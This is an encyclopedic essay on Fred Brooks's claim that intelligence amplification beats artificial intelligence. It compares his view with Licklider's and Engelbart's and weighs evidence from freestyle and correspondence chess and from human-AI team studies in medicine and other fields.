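# Fred Brooks on intelligence amplification versus artificial intelligence: the line from Licklider and Engelbart, and the later debate

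## What did Fred Brooks claim, and on what grounds?

Intelligence amplification (IA) uses computers to make a person's thinking more effective, while the person still does part of the work. It is usually contrasted with artificial intelligence (AI), in the sense of a machine that imitates a mind and works on a problem by itself. J.C.R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart had both argued for close partnerships between people and computers by the early 1960s, but the formula "IA > AI" comes from a lecture by the American computer scientist Frederick P. Brooks, Jr. (1931–2022).

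Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 family of computers and then, in 1964, founded the computer science department at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. His research there was mostly in interactive graphics for scientists. A biochemist, for example, could use a screen, knobs and joysticks to rotate a protein model and pull at its parts. He gave the lecture in July 1994 at SIGGRAPH, the computer graphics conference, as the first winner of the Allen Newell Award. Newell was a founder of AI, and Brooks praised him warmly before criticising the field's goals.

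### The wording of the inequality

Brooks (1996), in *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II*, the printed version of the lecture, wrote the thesis as "IA > AI". He explained that intelligence amplifying systems can beat AI systems "at any given level of available systems technology", or in other words that "a machine and a mind can beat a mind-imitating machine working by itself".

Brooks said that a person with a computer "can" beat an autonomous program, not that every user, or even a typical one, will beat every such program. A clumsy tool, or a user who ignores good advice, is therefore weak evidence against his claim. This distinction is easily lost in retellings. *Can Big Data Beat the Humans Who Compile It?* (Mind Matters, 2018) makes a much stronger claim in its subtitle, that human intelligence with AI's help "will always beat" AI alone.

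The phrase about technology means that the person's tools and the competing machine must date from the same time. If a person with this year's software beats a ten-year-old program, that isn't evidence for or against the thesis. But the phrase also makes the thesis very broad, because "any given level" includes levels that nobody had reached in 1994. If *M(t)* is the best result any machine can get alone with technology of level *t*, and *T(t)* is the best result any person can get with a machine of the same level, Brooks's inequality is *T(t) > M(t)* for every *t*. If the person's tool may include the autonomous program, the person can accept whatever it proposes, so *T(t)* need not fall below *M(t)*, leaving aside the time this takes. The controversy is over the strict inequality, which requires that at every level the person still has something to add and can tell when to add it.

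"By itself" shows that Brooks was using "AI" here to mean a way of working more than a family of techniques. He had used the term differently eight years earlier. *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding* (2025) recounts that his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet" drew on the software engineer David Parnas to distinguish two meanings: the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve, and a particular set of heuristic or rule-based programming techniques. Neither definition depends on whether a person takes part. The 1994 contrast does, so the same chess program is AI when it plays alone and part of an IA system when it suggests moves to a grandmaster.

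Brooks proposed the thesis for cases where the objective is to solve very challenging problems. For cheap, routine work, a machine alone may be better value even if a person could improve its output a little, and Brooks would not have objected to that. The inequality concerns which approach gets the better result, and the lecture does not argue that a machine is easier to control with a person beside it.

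Brooks attached a bet to his claim. He said a computer might someday beat the world chess champion, and he would then like to see the champion play the machine with the help of "a powerful and suitable IA chess tool". He would bet on the champion's side. The terms favor the human side, which gets the best player in the world and a tool made for the job. Brooks did not specify how many games the two sides should play, how long they should have to think, or whether the tool could contain the program that had just won. The bet also covers only chess at one level of technology, so even a clear win would leave most of his thesis untested.

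### Why he preferred amplification

Much of the lecture has nothing to do with AI. It opens with the complaint that computer science has the wrong name. A scientist builds in order to study, Brooks argued, and an engineer studies in order to build; people in computing make things, and mostly things that others use to make something else. That makes them toolsmiths, and a toolsmith succeeds "as, and only as, the users of his tool succeed with his aid". He took the test seriously. A tool from his laboratory had to be so easy that a full professor could use it and so productive that full professors would. (Doctoral students did not count, because they will put up with any crummy tool that moves the thesis along.)

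This is a reason to build amplifiers, but not to expect them to outperform artificial intelligence. Researchers could be right to judge their work by their users' success and still find that, on some problems, users do best by handing the whole job to a machine.

His complaints about AI bear more directly on his thesis. He thought AI had absorbed too large a share of American public spending on computer science research and, worse, had drawn off the very best minds of a generation. He gave no figures for either claim. He credited the field with some impressive by-products, including new data structures and programming languages, but he judged the return on its main objectives small, citing the state of speech and handwriting recognition. Brooks had seen some of this fairly close up. The curriculum vitae in *Frederick Phillips Brooks, Jr* (UNC Department of Computer Science, 2007) shows that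 he served on the Defense Science Board's task force on AI in 1983–84 and on the technical advisory board of Teknowledge, an expert-systems company, from 1982 to 1987.

Brooks's most concrete example was expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. For a while they had looked like AI's one triumph. Then, according to Brooks, builders ran into trouble at somewhere between 2,500 and 3,000 rules. As the world changes, someone has to add or alter rules and check that each change is consistent with the rest. Brooks gave no formula, but the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of rules. With 300 rules, there are about 45,000 pairs that might conflict, and with 3,000 there are about 4.5 million. The technology was still useful, and many systems with a few hundred rules worked, but it could not be extended endlessly as people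 had hoped. Brooks approved when AI researchers became more modest and began to offer a "pilot's assistant" or a "drilling advisor", products meant to help a professional with the job.

The difficulty he described is real for rules that people write and maintain by hand, but a system that learns its behaviour from data has no such rules to keep consistent.

Brooks also wanted research on "broad-band channels" between minds and machines, since machines that help minds rather than replace them have to be connected to them. Computer graphics was central because vision is the widest channel into the head, though he told his audience not to neglect sound and touch. For communication from people to machines, he thought typed characters were usually the wrong medium. People tell each other what they want by speaking and pointing, and they ought to be able to do the same with a computer. He said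 this work had not received even a small fraction of the attention given to AI, but he was speaking to graphics researchers and asking for more attention to their own subject.

### The idea before the slogan

Brooks already held these views before 1994. Reed (2011), in *Intellectual Amplification via Computing*, retells a story that Brooks used to tell about his first days at Chapel Hill. He went to a senior administrator, explained that he was in the intelligence amplification business, and asked who on campus would benefit most from having their intelligence amplified. The story is second-hand and may have been embellished over time, but the term "intelligence amplification" fits what Brooks was publishing by the 1970s.

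The toolsmith argument dates from a conference paper, *The Computer "Scientist" as Toolsmith* (Brooks, 1977), and the lecture repeats whole passages of it. In the paper, Brooks explained how his laboratory picked its problems. It looked for applications that were too much for unaided human skill, where brute-force computing was "currently hopeless", and where someone had to guide the computation with human pattern recognition, a grasp of the whole context and experienced judgement. On such problems, he wrote, the computer acts as an "intelligence amplifier". He argued that because first-class trained minds are scarce in any field, making each of them more productive brings a large benefit.

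Eleven years later, in *Grasping Reality Through Illusion*, Brooks (1988) came nearest to explaining why a person and a machine together should beat the machine alone. He considered supercomputer jobs that run for hours or days, many of which are searches through a large space of possibilities, and proposed letting the investigator watch the intermediate results and steer. The computation would not wait for the investigator, but guidance that lagged 5 to 15 minutes behind could still keep it out of many dead ends. He said the investigator can usually prune and direct such a search far better than any pre-programmed test. A person knows the problem the search is meant to serve and may recognise a pattern from earlier searches that failed. A person can also bet on an informed hunch, which no sensible scientist would let a blind program do.

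The claim about steering explains what the human adds, but Brooks asserted it without testing it. In the same address, he divided knowledge about interfaces into findings, which rest on sound experiments; observations, which report what real users did; and rules-of-thumb, which are generalisations that investigators believe firmly enough to sign. By these definitions, both the claim about steering and "IA > AI" are rules-of-thumb.

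### What the experiments measured

Brooks had experiments, and some were good. In the best one in the 1977 paper, J. S. Prokop recruited 22 inventory managers from nearby industry, gave them a course in modern methods, and put each of them through two 24-month simulations. In each simulation, twelve stock-management policies ran side by side against the same demand. The managers saw the results and ranked the policies every simulated month, then made a final recommendation, as if to their boss, when they felt ready. They used tables and plots on an interactive screen in one simulation and the same kinds of tables and plots on paper in the other.

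Managers took an average of 52 minutes to reach a decision with the screen and 82 minutes on paper. With the screen, they decided after seeing 9.2 simulated months of data instead of 11.3, yet their decisions tended to be better. All three differences were statistically significant, with the difference in decision quality significant at the 5% level. Brooks was delighted and a little astonished that what he called an "electronic page-turner" could do so much.

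J. J. Batter's experiment gave less clear results. Students moved a small knob within a two-inch square while motors pushed back on the hand, as a force field would push on a particle. The control group used the same equipment with the motors unplugged. Among science majors, those who felt the forces learned the fields better than the controls did, and a repeat with another group of physics students gave the same result. Among other students, the gain was small enough to be chance. Brooks had expected the device to help the less motivated most, and said he remained "surprised and puzzled". *Project GROPE* (Brooks, Ouh-Young and colleagues, 1990) describes how this line of work, which started in 1967, went from a two-dimensional system to a full display of the forces between molecules. By the time of the lecture, Brooks could report that force displays made molecular docking up to twice as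 fast.

GRIP-75 was a working tool where the others were experiments. Biochemists used it to fit a model of a molecule into the electron-density map that X-ray crystallography produces. The chemist moved pieces of the molecule with joysticks and knobs, and a program relaxed the distorted bonds towards their ideal lengths and angles. By 1977, Brooks reported, nine teams from six universities had used the system for about 1,000 hours and had published at least seven papers with its help. Users said the fitting went four to ten times faster. (They also had a computer science graduate student on hand as a "shepherd", whom Brooks counted as an important part of the tool.)

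These studies are fairly convincing evidence that computers can amplify a skilled person, though the person has to want the help, judging by Batter's students. They offer almost no evidence for the inequality, because none of them tested a machine working alone. Prokop compared managers using a screen with managers using paper, Batter compared students with and without force feedback, and the GRIP-75 users compared the system with their own earlier practice. Prokop's design could hardly have included a program working alone, because he scored each recommendation by its consistency with the ranking that the same manager made after seeing all 24 months. He chose this method deliberately, since weighing lost sales against storage costs is a matter of judgement, but it left no common standard for comparing a program with the managers.

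The laboratory also sought out tasks on which computers alone were hopeless and people alone were not enough. A person and a computer working together will almost by definition do better on such tasks, so success there is weak evidence about tasks chosen some other way.

In 1977 Brooks described problems that brute force could not "currently" solve, which leaves open that better machines might solve them. The 1994 thesis drops that restriction and applies to any level of technology, but his evidence against AI (the rule bases, the poor speech recognition) was all about the technology of his own time. To get from that evidence to the thesis, he needed a further premise, that the human mind will always have something to contribute that the machine of the day lacks. Brooks plainly had a high regard for the mind, and the lecture treats the human power to make things as a gift from God just before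 it turns to AI. But he never offered that as a reason for the inequality, and he gave no other reason.

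## How does Brooks's claim differ from Licklider's and Engelbart's?

The term "intelligence amplifier" goes back to the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, about twenty years before Brooks used it. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) argued that solving a problem is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of "appropriate selection", meaning picking the right number, path or word from all the possible ones. A machine can amplify selection much as a crane amplifies its driver's strength, by drawing on some other source. Ashby's example was a water bath that needs 36,500 corrections a year, each a one-bit choice between warmer and cooler. If someone can make a thermostat using 1,000 bits of choice, those 1,000 bits yield the year's 36,500, an amplification of about 36 times.

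Once a thermostat works, nobody has to tend it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* illustrates Ashby's idea with a chess program that weighs more alternatives than its programmer could and makes better decisions. In Brooks's 1994 vocabulary, that program is AI when it plays alone. Ashby didn't separate intelligence amplification from AI in this way, and he wondered whether people might build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

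### Licklider's interim

J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded interactive computing at the American defence agency ARPA, wanted a closer partnership between people and computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) borrowed the term "symbiosis" from biology, giving the example of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other. He excluded tools that merely extend a person's arm or eye, as well as the "semi-automatic" systems of his day, in which the human operators mostly did what the designers had been unable to automate.

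Licklider's evidence was a record he tried to keep, in the spring and summer of 1957, of what he did in the hours he regarded as work. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs, teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, and no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent hours converting the figures to a comparable form, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it involved.

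The 85 per cent gives a rough ceiling on the time a computer could have saved Licklider. If a machine had done all the preparation instantly, the other 15 per cent would have taken as long as before, so he would have finished the same work between six and seven times as fast (1/0.15). That leaves out the problems he had been avoiding, which he might then have tried. But it compares Licklider with a machine to Licklider without one, and he makes the same kind of comparison in his summary, where he promises that the partnership will do better than "man alone". He had few machines working alone to compare the partnership with. One program could prove theorems in plane geometry about as fast as Brooklyn high school students, and it made similar mistakes.

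Licklider's proposed division of labour follows from the diary. People would set the goals, "at least in the early years". They would also frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the very unlikely events that no program covered. Those events mattered because there are so many of them that their probabilities add up. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, draw the graphs and do the routine work between decisions. It could also try some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but people would do most of that.

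Licklider identified five obstacles. Computers were too fast and too expensive for one person to use alone, so many people would have to share each machine. Memory cost too much, and finding anything in it took too long. Computers needed step-by-step instructions, whereas people prefer to give each other goals. Most computers had nothing better than an electric typewriter for communicating with their users. Brooks was still complaining about typing and speech recognition in 1994, although Licklider had reported that several organisations would happily take on a five-year project to build a recogniser for 2,000 clearly spoken words.

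Licklider did not expect the partnership between people and computers to last. He called symbiosis "probably not the ultimate paradigm", thought it "entirely possible" that machines would outdo the brain in most of its functions, and conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". The concession was partly tactical, since he said he wanted to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", but the word "other" shows that he counted himself among them. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That would leave five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

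Licklider's range was too wide to be much of a forecast, but he did say that the partnership would end. In effect, he accepted Brooks's inequality up to some unknown level of technology, but not beyond it. If a machine ever becomes so good that no human partner can improve on it, that would refute Brooks's claim but not Licklider's.

### Engelbart's system

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, was less interested in how people compare with machines than in how they already solve problems far too big to take in at once. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, wrote that their culture gives them four kinds of help. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language, in his sense, covers the concepts a person thinks with and the symbols attached to them. Methodology means the procedures and strategies for doing a job, and training enables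 a person to use the other three. He called the combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

Because the parts depend on one another, a small improvement in one can improve others. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that the writer could run over lines of an old draft to have the machine retype them. This would save some typing, but by making text easy to rearrange, it would also let the writer put down thoughts in any order and sort them out later, follow more complicated trains of thought, and keep files that used to be too much trouble.

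Engelbart tested the idea in reverse, because making a tool worse was easier than making it better. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. They wrote more slowly and less precisely, and had to write larger when they hurried. Copying the passage a second time tired the hand. Engelbart then asked what would have become of commerce, government and long written arguments if nobody had ever had a handier pencil. The experiment shows that a bad tool makes writing slow and tiring. Anything beyond that is conjecture, though not unreasonable.

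H-LAM/T also has no letter for motivation, although Engelbart mentioned it in passing. Nielsen (2015), in slides for a discussion of Engelbart's report, suggested that emotional involvement may be the main factor, since a committed person with bad tools often does better than an uncommitted person with great ones. Batter's force-feedback experiment at Chapel Hill also suggests that motivation matters, since the keen students gained while the clock-watchers mostly did not.

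During the study, people joked that Engelbart wanted an "intelligence amplifier", a term he credited to Ashby. He rejected it at first because he hoped to match people's existing intelligence better to their problems, not to make them cleverer. He later accepted it, provided that the amplified intelligence was understood to belong to the whole system rather than to the person inside it. In that sense, he wrote, the development of "artificial intelligence" had been "going on for centuries". Brooks could not have used "artificial intelligence" that way in 1994, because his thesis depends on contrasting AI with IA.

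To improve such a system, Engelbart proposed making the quickest gains first and using them to achieve the next ones. His group would start by giving computer programmers a screen and minute-by-minute help from a computer, because programmers with better tools could use them to build even better ones. This strategy became known as bootstrapping. In December 1968 he demonstrated the results at a conference in San Francisco, including the mouse, linked documents and two people working on the same text from different places. The demonstration showed that the system worked, but not that it helped its users solve problems better.

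### Where the three differ

Licklider, Engelbart and Brooks all wanted people and computers to work closely together, but Brooks made a different comparison. Licklider and Engelbart asked how much better a person does with a computer than alone, whereas Brooks compared the two working together with a computer working alone. Someone can therefore accept everything Licklider and Engelbart said about augmenting people and still think Brooks's claim is wrong.

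They also wanted the computer to amplify different things. Licklider had technical thinking in mind, especially before anyone has worked out what the question is. Brooks meant an expert's power to solve a hard problem, and Engelbart meant the whole system of person, tools, concepts and habits. This affects what counts as a fair test. Brooks wanted tools so easy that a full professor could use them, while Engelbart was willing to consider changes that needed years of special training, very expensive equipment or even special drugs. Engelbart might well have objected to a match in which the world chess champion had to play with a new tool without time to develop a new way of playing.

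Much of the work that Brooks reserved for people in 1977 is work that Licklider had reserved for them in 1960. A list like that goes out of date as machines improve. Engelbart's framework does not depend on one, because he expected to keep redesigning how people and their artifacts shared the work. In his example of an architect designing a house at a screen, the computer works out that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road on midsummer mornings. If a later program also proposed a fix, the architect would have less to do, but the architect and the computer would still be working together as an H-LAM/T system.

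Licklider predicted a limited period of partnership between people and computers. Engelbart set out a programme of improvement that could continue indefinitely, even if machines overtook people. Brooks claimed that a person working with a machine can beat a machine working alone, and he set no end date. His claim is the boldest of the three and the most vulnerable to a single good counterexample.

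Only Brooks argued against autonomous machines as a goal. Licklider looked forward to computers that would accept a goal and devise their own procedures for reaching it. That is close to what people now call an agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. Brooks told AI researchers that their original goals had "sent the discipline off in the wrong direction". He meant that they had chosen a poor way to solve hard problems, and he did not argue that an autonomous machine would be dangerous.

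### Did Brooks take the idea from them?

The printed lecture has six references. Brooks cited his own 1977 paper, an article by the computer pioneer Heinz Zemanek, books by J.R.R. Tolkien, Dorothy Sayers and the media critic Neil Postman, and Webster's dictionary. The 1977 paper has 22, and neither list includes Licklider, Engelbart or Ashby, despite the shared term. (All three men did consult the second edition of Webster's: Licklider for "symbiosis", Engelbart for "synergism" and Brooks for "science".)

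Brooks acknowledged Ivan Sutherland, a founder of computer graphics, as his influence. In 1977 he cited three of Sutherland's papers and credited two, both from a 1965 congress, with setting the field's research programme of making the image on a screen ever more like the view through a window. According to SIGCIS's *Virtual Environments and Historical Contexts*, an account of one of his later talks, Brooks traced his interest in graphics to a talk he heard in 1965, very probably Sutherland's. He began *Is There Any Real Virtue In Virtual Reality?* (Brooks, 1998) with "Sutherland's 1965 Vision", and the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Fred Brooks on Virtual Environments* describes him opening a lecture there with Sutherland's comparison of the screen to a window.

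Sutherland took over Licklider's office at ARPA in 1964, so Licklider's ideas could have reached Brooks indirectly. Brooks may also have read Licklider and Engelbart and seen no need to cite them in an award lecture. But neither paper documents their influence, and a shared term is weak evidence of it.

Others placed Brooks in this tradition before his 1994 lecture. In about 1990, the writer Howard Rheingold described using the force-feedback arm at Chapel Hill in *Travels in Virtual Reality*, an article for the Whole Earth Review. He recalled fitting a model of a cancer drug into a protein with the arm, though he knew very little chemistry. Later in the article, he placed another researcher in the tradition of Engelbart and Brooks, associating Engelbart with "intellectual augmentation" and Brooks with "intellectual amplification".

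The account of AI and IA as rival schools came from other writers. *The Relevance Of Peircean Semiotic To Computational Intelligence Augmentation* (Ransdell, 2002) attributes the distinction to the philosopher Peter Skagestad. In a 1993 passage quoted in *intelligence augmentation meeting vannevar and douglas* (Lyons, 2018), Skagestad wrote that the pioneers of personal computing had started from the nature of human thinking, not the nature of the computer.

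In *Two computer scientists, two visions*, the journalist John Markoff (2024) described the split between AI and intelligence amplification (IA) through two laboratories on either side of Stanford in the early 1960s. John McCarthy set out to build a thinking machine in one, Engelbart set out to extend the mind in the other, and the Pentagon funded both. Markoff's account leaves out Brooks and Licklider. Licklider would fit it badly because he was enthusiastic about AI but wanted symbiosis first. Engelbart's remark about centuries of "artificial intelligence" is also hard to reconcile with it. Markoff himself pointed out that amplifying some people's minds can mean needing fewer people. He now thinks AI and IA may be merging, mainly because people can talk to computers in ordinary language.

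### AI as a source of tools

Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had already proposed a different kind of merger in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), which cites Engelbart's report. They distinguished two uses of a computer. In "cognitive outsourcing", a person hands over a problem and gets back an answer. In "cognitive transformation", the person gets something new to think with, as mathematicians did when Descartes showed them how to turn geometry into algebra. They argued that AI can help with cognitive transformation as well as outsourcing.

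Their main example is a tool for designing typefaces. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts can produce a letter on a 64-by-64-pixel grid from 40 numbers, instead of the 4,096 needed to describe every pixel. To make a control for boldness, the user picks some bold fonts and some ordinary ones, and the program averages the 40 numbers for each group and subtracts the ordinary average from the bold one. Adding this difference to the 40 numbers for a new font makes the font bolder, and adding a larger multiple of it makes the font bolder still. Nobody programmed in the rules that type designers follow, but the network learned some of them from the examples. When the tool thickens a capital A, for instance, it lowers the bar and keeps the enclosed space open.

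The results were crude, and many capital Qs lost their tails. One *b* may also not suit every font. In a model of faces, a similar control for smiles also made people look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training pictures were smiling. Carter and Nielsen presented prototypes but did not test whether designers do better work with them. They admitted that their criterion, whether a tool helps people think and create in new ways, is subjective and hard to measure.

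Still, the font tool makes Brooks's choice between research programmes look less stark, because the AI research he saw as a diversion makes this amplifier possible. A better network would improve the tool, but it would also produce better fonts without a user. The example therefore gives no reason to think that a person using the tool will keep outperforming the network alone.

Carter and Nielsen accepted that machines may eventually exceed people at most or all cognitive tasks. They thought that changing how people think would be worthwhile even then, just as it is worth learning to play Go well when a machine plays it better. Their argument is a reason to build amplifiers even if Brooks's inequality turns out to be false, but it won't persuade someone who only wants the best possible result, such as the best font.

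## Does a person with a machine still beat the machine alone?

The first half of Brooks's wager was settled in 1997, three years after the lecture, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Testing the second half required Kasparov to play the machine again with the help of a good chess tool, and there seems to be no record of such a match.

### From Advanced Chess to freestyle

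Kasparov had a related idea, called Advanced Chess. In June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each had a 333 MHz Pentium II to consult. The player Juan Molina, writing as Ozymandias (2019), recalls that they could get help from a database or an engine (a chess-playing program), but not both. Other leading players took part in later years, until 2002. Both sides always had a computer, so the León matches did not test how a person with a computer does against a computer alone.

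Freestyle chess tournaments came closer to testing the bet. Entrants may use any programs, computers and human helpers, or leave everything to an engine, so human-computer teams, known as centaurs, play against machines playing alone. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. As ChessBase reported in *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), no entry that relied mainly on its computer reached the semifinals of the first tournament. Three of the four semifinalists were teams with grandmasters. The fourth, ZackS, was two amateurs from New Hampshire, rated 1685 and 1398, who faced some opponents rated 1,000 points higher. They ran four commercial engines on three ordinary computers and won the final 2.5–1.5 against a grandmaster and his even stronger colleague.

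The tournament supported Brooks's inequality, but it gave less support to his choice of the world champion as the human partner. Two club players did better than grandmasters, apparently because they were better at running engines. That result fits better with Engelbart's view that methods and training mattered as much as the machine.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the quality of moves in 850 performances from the freestyle events and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He had the engine Stockfish 4 examine every game, then ranked the performances. If the two groups had played equally well, freestyle would have taken about 50 of the top 100 places. It took 85 when Regan ranked performances by how often a player's move matched Stockfish's first choice, but slightly fewer than 50 when he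 ranked them by average error per move, whether or not he scaled the errors to allow for lopsided positions.

Regan traced the weaker result to one series of engine matches. The engines in that series had two hours for their first 40 moves, while the freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the game plus a few seconds a move. This may explain some of the difference. The teams may also have usually chosen well and occasionally blundered badly, though the rankings can't show whether they did. Because Stockfish was used to judge the moves, a team got no credit for finding a better move than Stockfish's.

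### The lead disappears

In 2014 centaurs (people playing with engines) were still slightly ahead of engines playing alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports the results after 18 of 29 rounds of a 30-entrant tournament that Nickel was directing. In 96 games against engines alone, centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13. They had played White more often, which is an advantage, but averaging their results with each colour still gives them about 55 per cent of the points. If the two sides were equally strong, a split of wins at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten.

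The best machine, a private engine called Cryptic that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on very strong hardware, did better than that. In 30 games against centaurs, it won four, lost four and drew the rest. Brooks's inequality is about the best a machine can do alone, so Cryptic's even score matters more than the centaurs' lead over the field.

Jed Macosko, a physicist writing in Mind Matters, applied Brooks's wager to this history but made two claims that go further than the results. He argued that champions with chess tools "consistently beat" the machines for a decade or two after Deep Blue, which would mean that Brooks had won, and that the run ended when the engine Zor won a freestyle event called the Ultimate Challenge in 2017. The centaurs who beat machines were mostly not champions. A table in Ozymandias and Steamhammer's forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* gives Zor 11.5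 points from 20 games, against 11 for the best centaurs, in an event where most entrants drew at least 85 per cent of their games. Ozymandias added that Zor was lucky to meet two much weaker opponents, the second of whom repeated the first's losing line for 26 moves.

Half a point is no evidence that centaurs had become worse than engines. Players later discussed the few wins in another thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, by Anderson, Cumnor, Ozymandias and others. One player, Thomas Zipproth, attributed most of the wins to errors in prepared openings or to weak opponents. Ozymandias still thought a centaur played better than an engine, but by so little that the choice was "more a question of style than one of strength".

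### Correspondence chess

If people need time to add something, they should do best in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, described how he used to improve on the engines' choices, which is the sort of contribution Brooks had in mind. In one game, a well-known book and the engines of the time favoured castling, which wins a pawn but leads to a drawn ending. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an ending that he could win. He wrote that the engines could not search far enough ahead to find it, but a hard-working human could.

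In the final, played after neural-network engines arrived, Edwards spent 37 moves shuffling his pieces to get his opponent to advance a pawn. The next step of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw. He tried something else, and the game was still drawn. He won the title with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses.

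The results of the finals show the same change. According to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, 26 per cent of the games in the first final (1950–53) were draws, compared with 82 per cent in the 26th and 93 per cent in the 30th. The share fell to 87.5 per cent when Edwards won, but only because one player lost 13 of his 16 games. Only four of the other 123 games had a winner. A commenter on *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran a couple of that player's losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even, so bad chess was probably not the reason he lost. Ten players shared the 33rd title. In the 34th final, 54 per cent of the games had finished by August 2026, and Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026) noted that they were "unfortunately all in draws!"

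Everyone in these finals is a person with an engine, so the draws show only that strong players with days to think can no longer add enough to beat each other. They don't show that people make the engines' play worse. If correct play leads to a draw, there may be nothing left to add. One participant in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, suggested entering a correspondence event with Stockfish running for three minutes a move, and expected to draw every game. That would test an engine alone against people with engines, but he knew nobody who could be bothered to do it.

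Brooks set no limit on the level of technology, so even a tie between a person with a machine and the machine alone is a problem for his claim. In ordinary chess, nobody can now show that adding a person gives a measurable advantage. Brooks would probably have won his bet in 1998 or 2005, but his general claim looks false for chess today.

### Why a team can do worse than its machine

A centaur, or human-engine chess team, often does worse than the engine alone, even though the team could match the engine by always playing its moves. Someone has to decide when to copy the engine and when to overrule it, and can choose wrongly.

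Suppose a machine answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 90 right, and a person then overrides 10 of its answers. Each override either corrects an error or spoils a right answer. If the person picks the 10 at random, on average they correct one error and spoil nine right answers, so the team gets 90 + 1 − 9 = 82 right. If *k* of the 10 overrides correct errors, the team gets 80 + 2*k* right, so the person has to be right in half of the overrides to match the machine alone.

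A better machine is harder for a person to improve on. If it gets 99 of 100 answers right, there is only one error to find, and a person who overrides 10 answers can get at most 91 right. Questions with more than two possible answers are harder still, because the person has to know the right answer as well as notice the error.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways people misjudge a machine's advice: they reject a correct recommendation because they don't understand it, accept a wrong one because the system seems authoritative, or grow less watchful after a long run of good answers. Chess has examples of people both rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice. In the Lichess discussion, one player described a correspondence game lost through a capture that even a weak engine rejects at once. In Nickel's tournament, Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check, but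 he trusted several engines that rated it no better than a draw and traded down into a level ending. His opponent, who was running a different engine, had seen the danger.

### Experiments outside chess

For other kinds of work, the usual starting point is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the teams beat people alone by 0.64 (augmentation), but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (no synergy).

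The results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the team beat both, by 0.46, but where the AI did better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments in the sample used the same design for different tasks. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's advice, while the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time. When they identified birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and the AI scored 73, but together they scored 90. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine. This skill mattered a great deal because the person made the final decision in over 95 per cent of the systems they studied.

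The bird task clearly supports Brooks, given the technology of the time. The hotel reviews don't refute him, because he was thinking of experts working on very hard problems, not paid online workers judging reviews. But if the explanation about trust is right, then as AI improves, the machine alone will beat a person with a machine on more tasks.

Newer studies show a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier sample. Across 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those the teams did worse, by 0.35, than the better of the person or the AI alone. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, but it would take many errors to turn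 that shortfall into an advantage.

Medicine has some of the best direct comparisons. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed six clinical settings and found that in every one, clinicians did better with a model's help than without it, but worse than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians got little or no benefit from a language model. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, and the median score was 76 per cent for those with the model and 74 per cent for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of 101 American physicians, access to GPT-5.4 improved the results, though not everyone who had access used it. None of the study's three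 groups tested the model alone, so it can't show whether the physicians were adding anything.

There are exceptions, even with fairly recent machines. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, found that students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than students without one or the model alone. Khosravi and Huo also found synergy, in a coding benchmark designed for collaboration.

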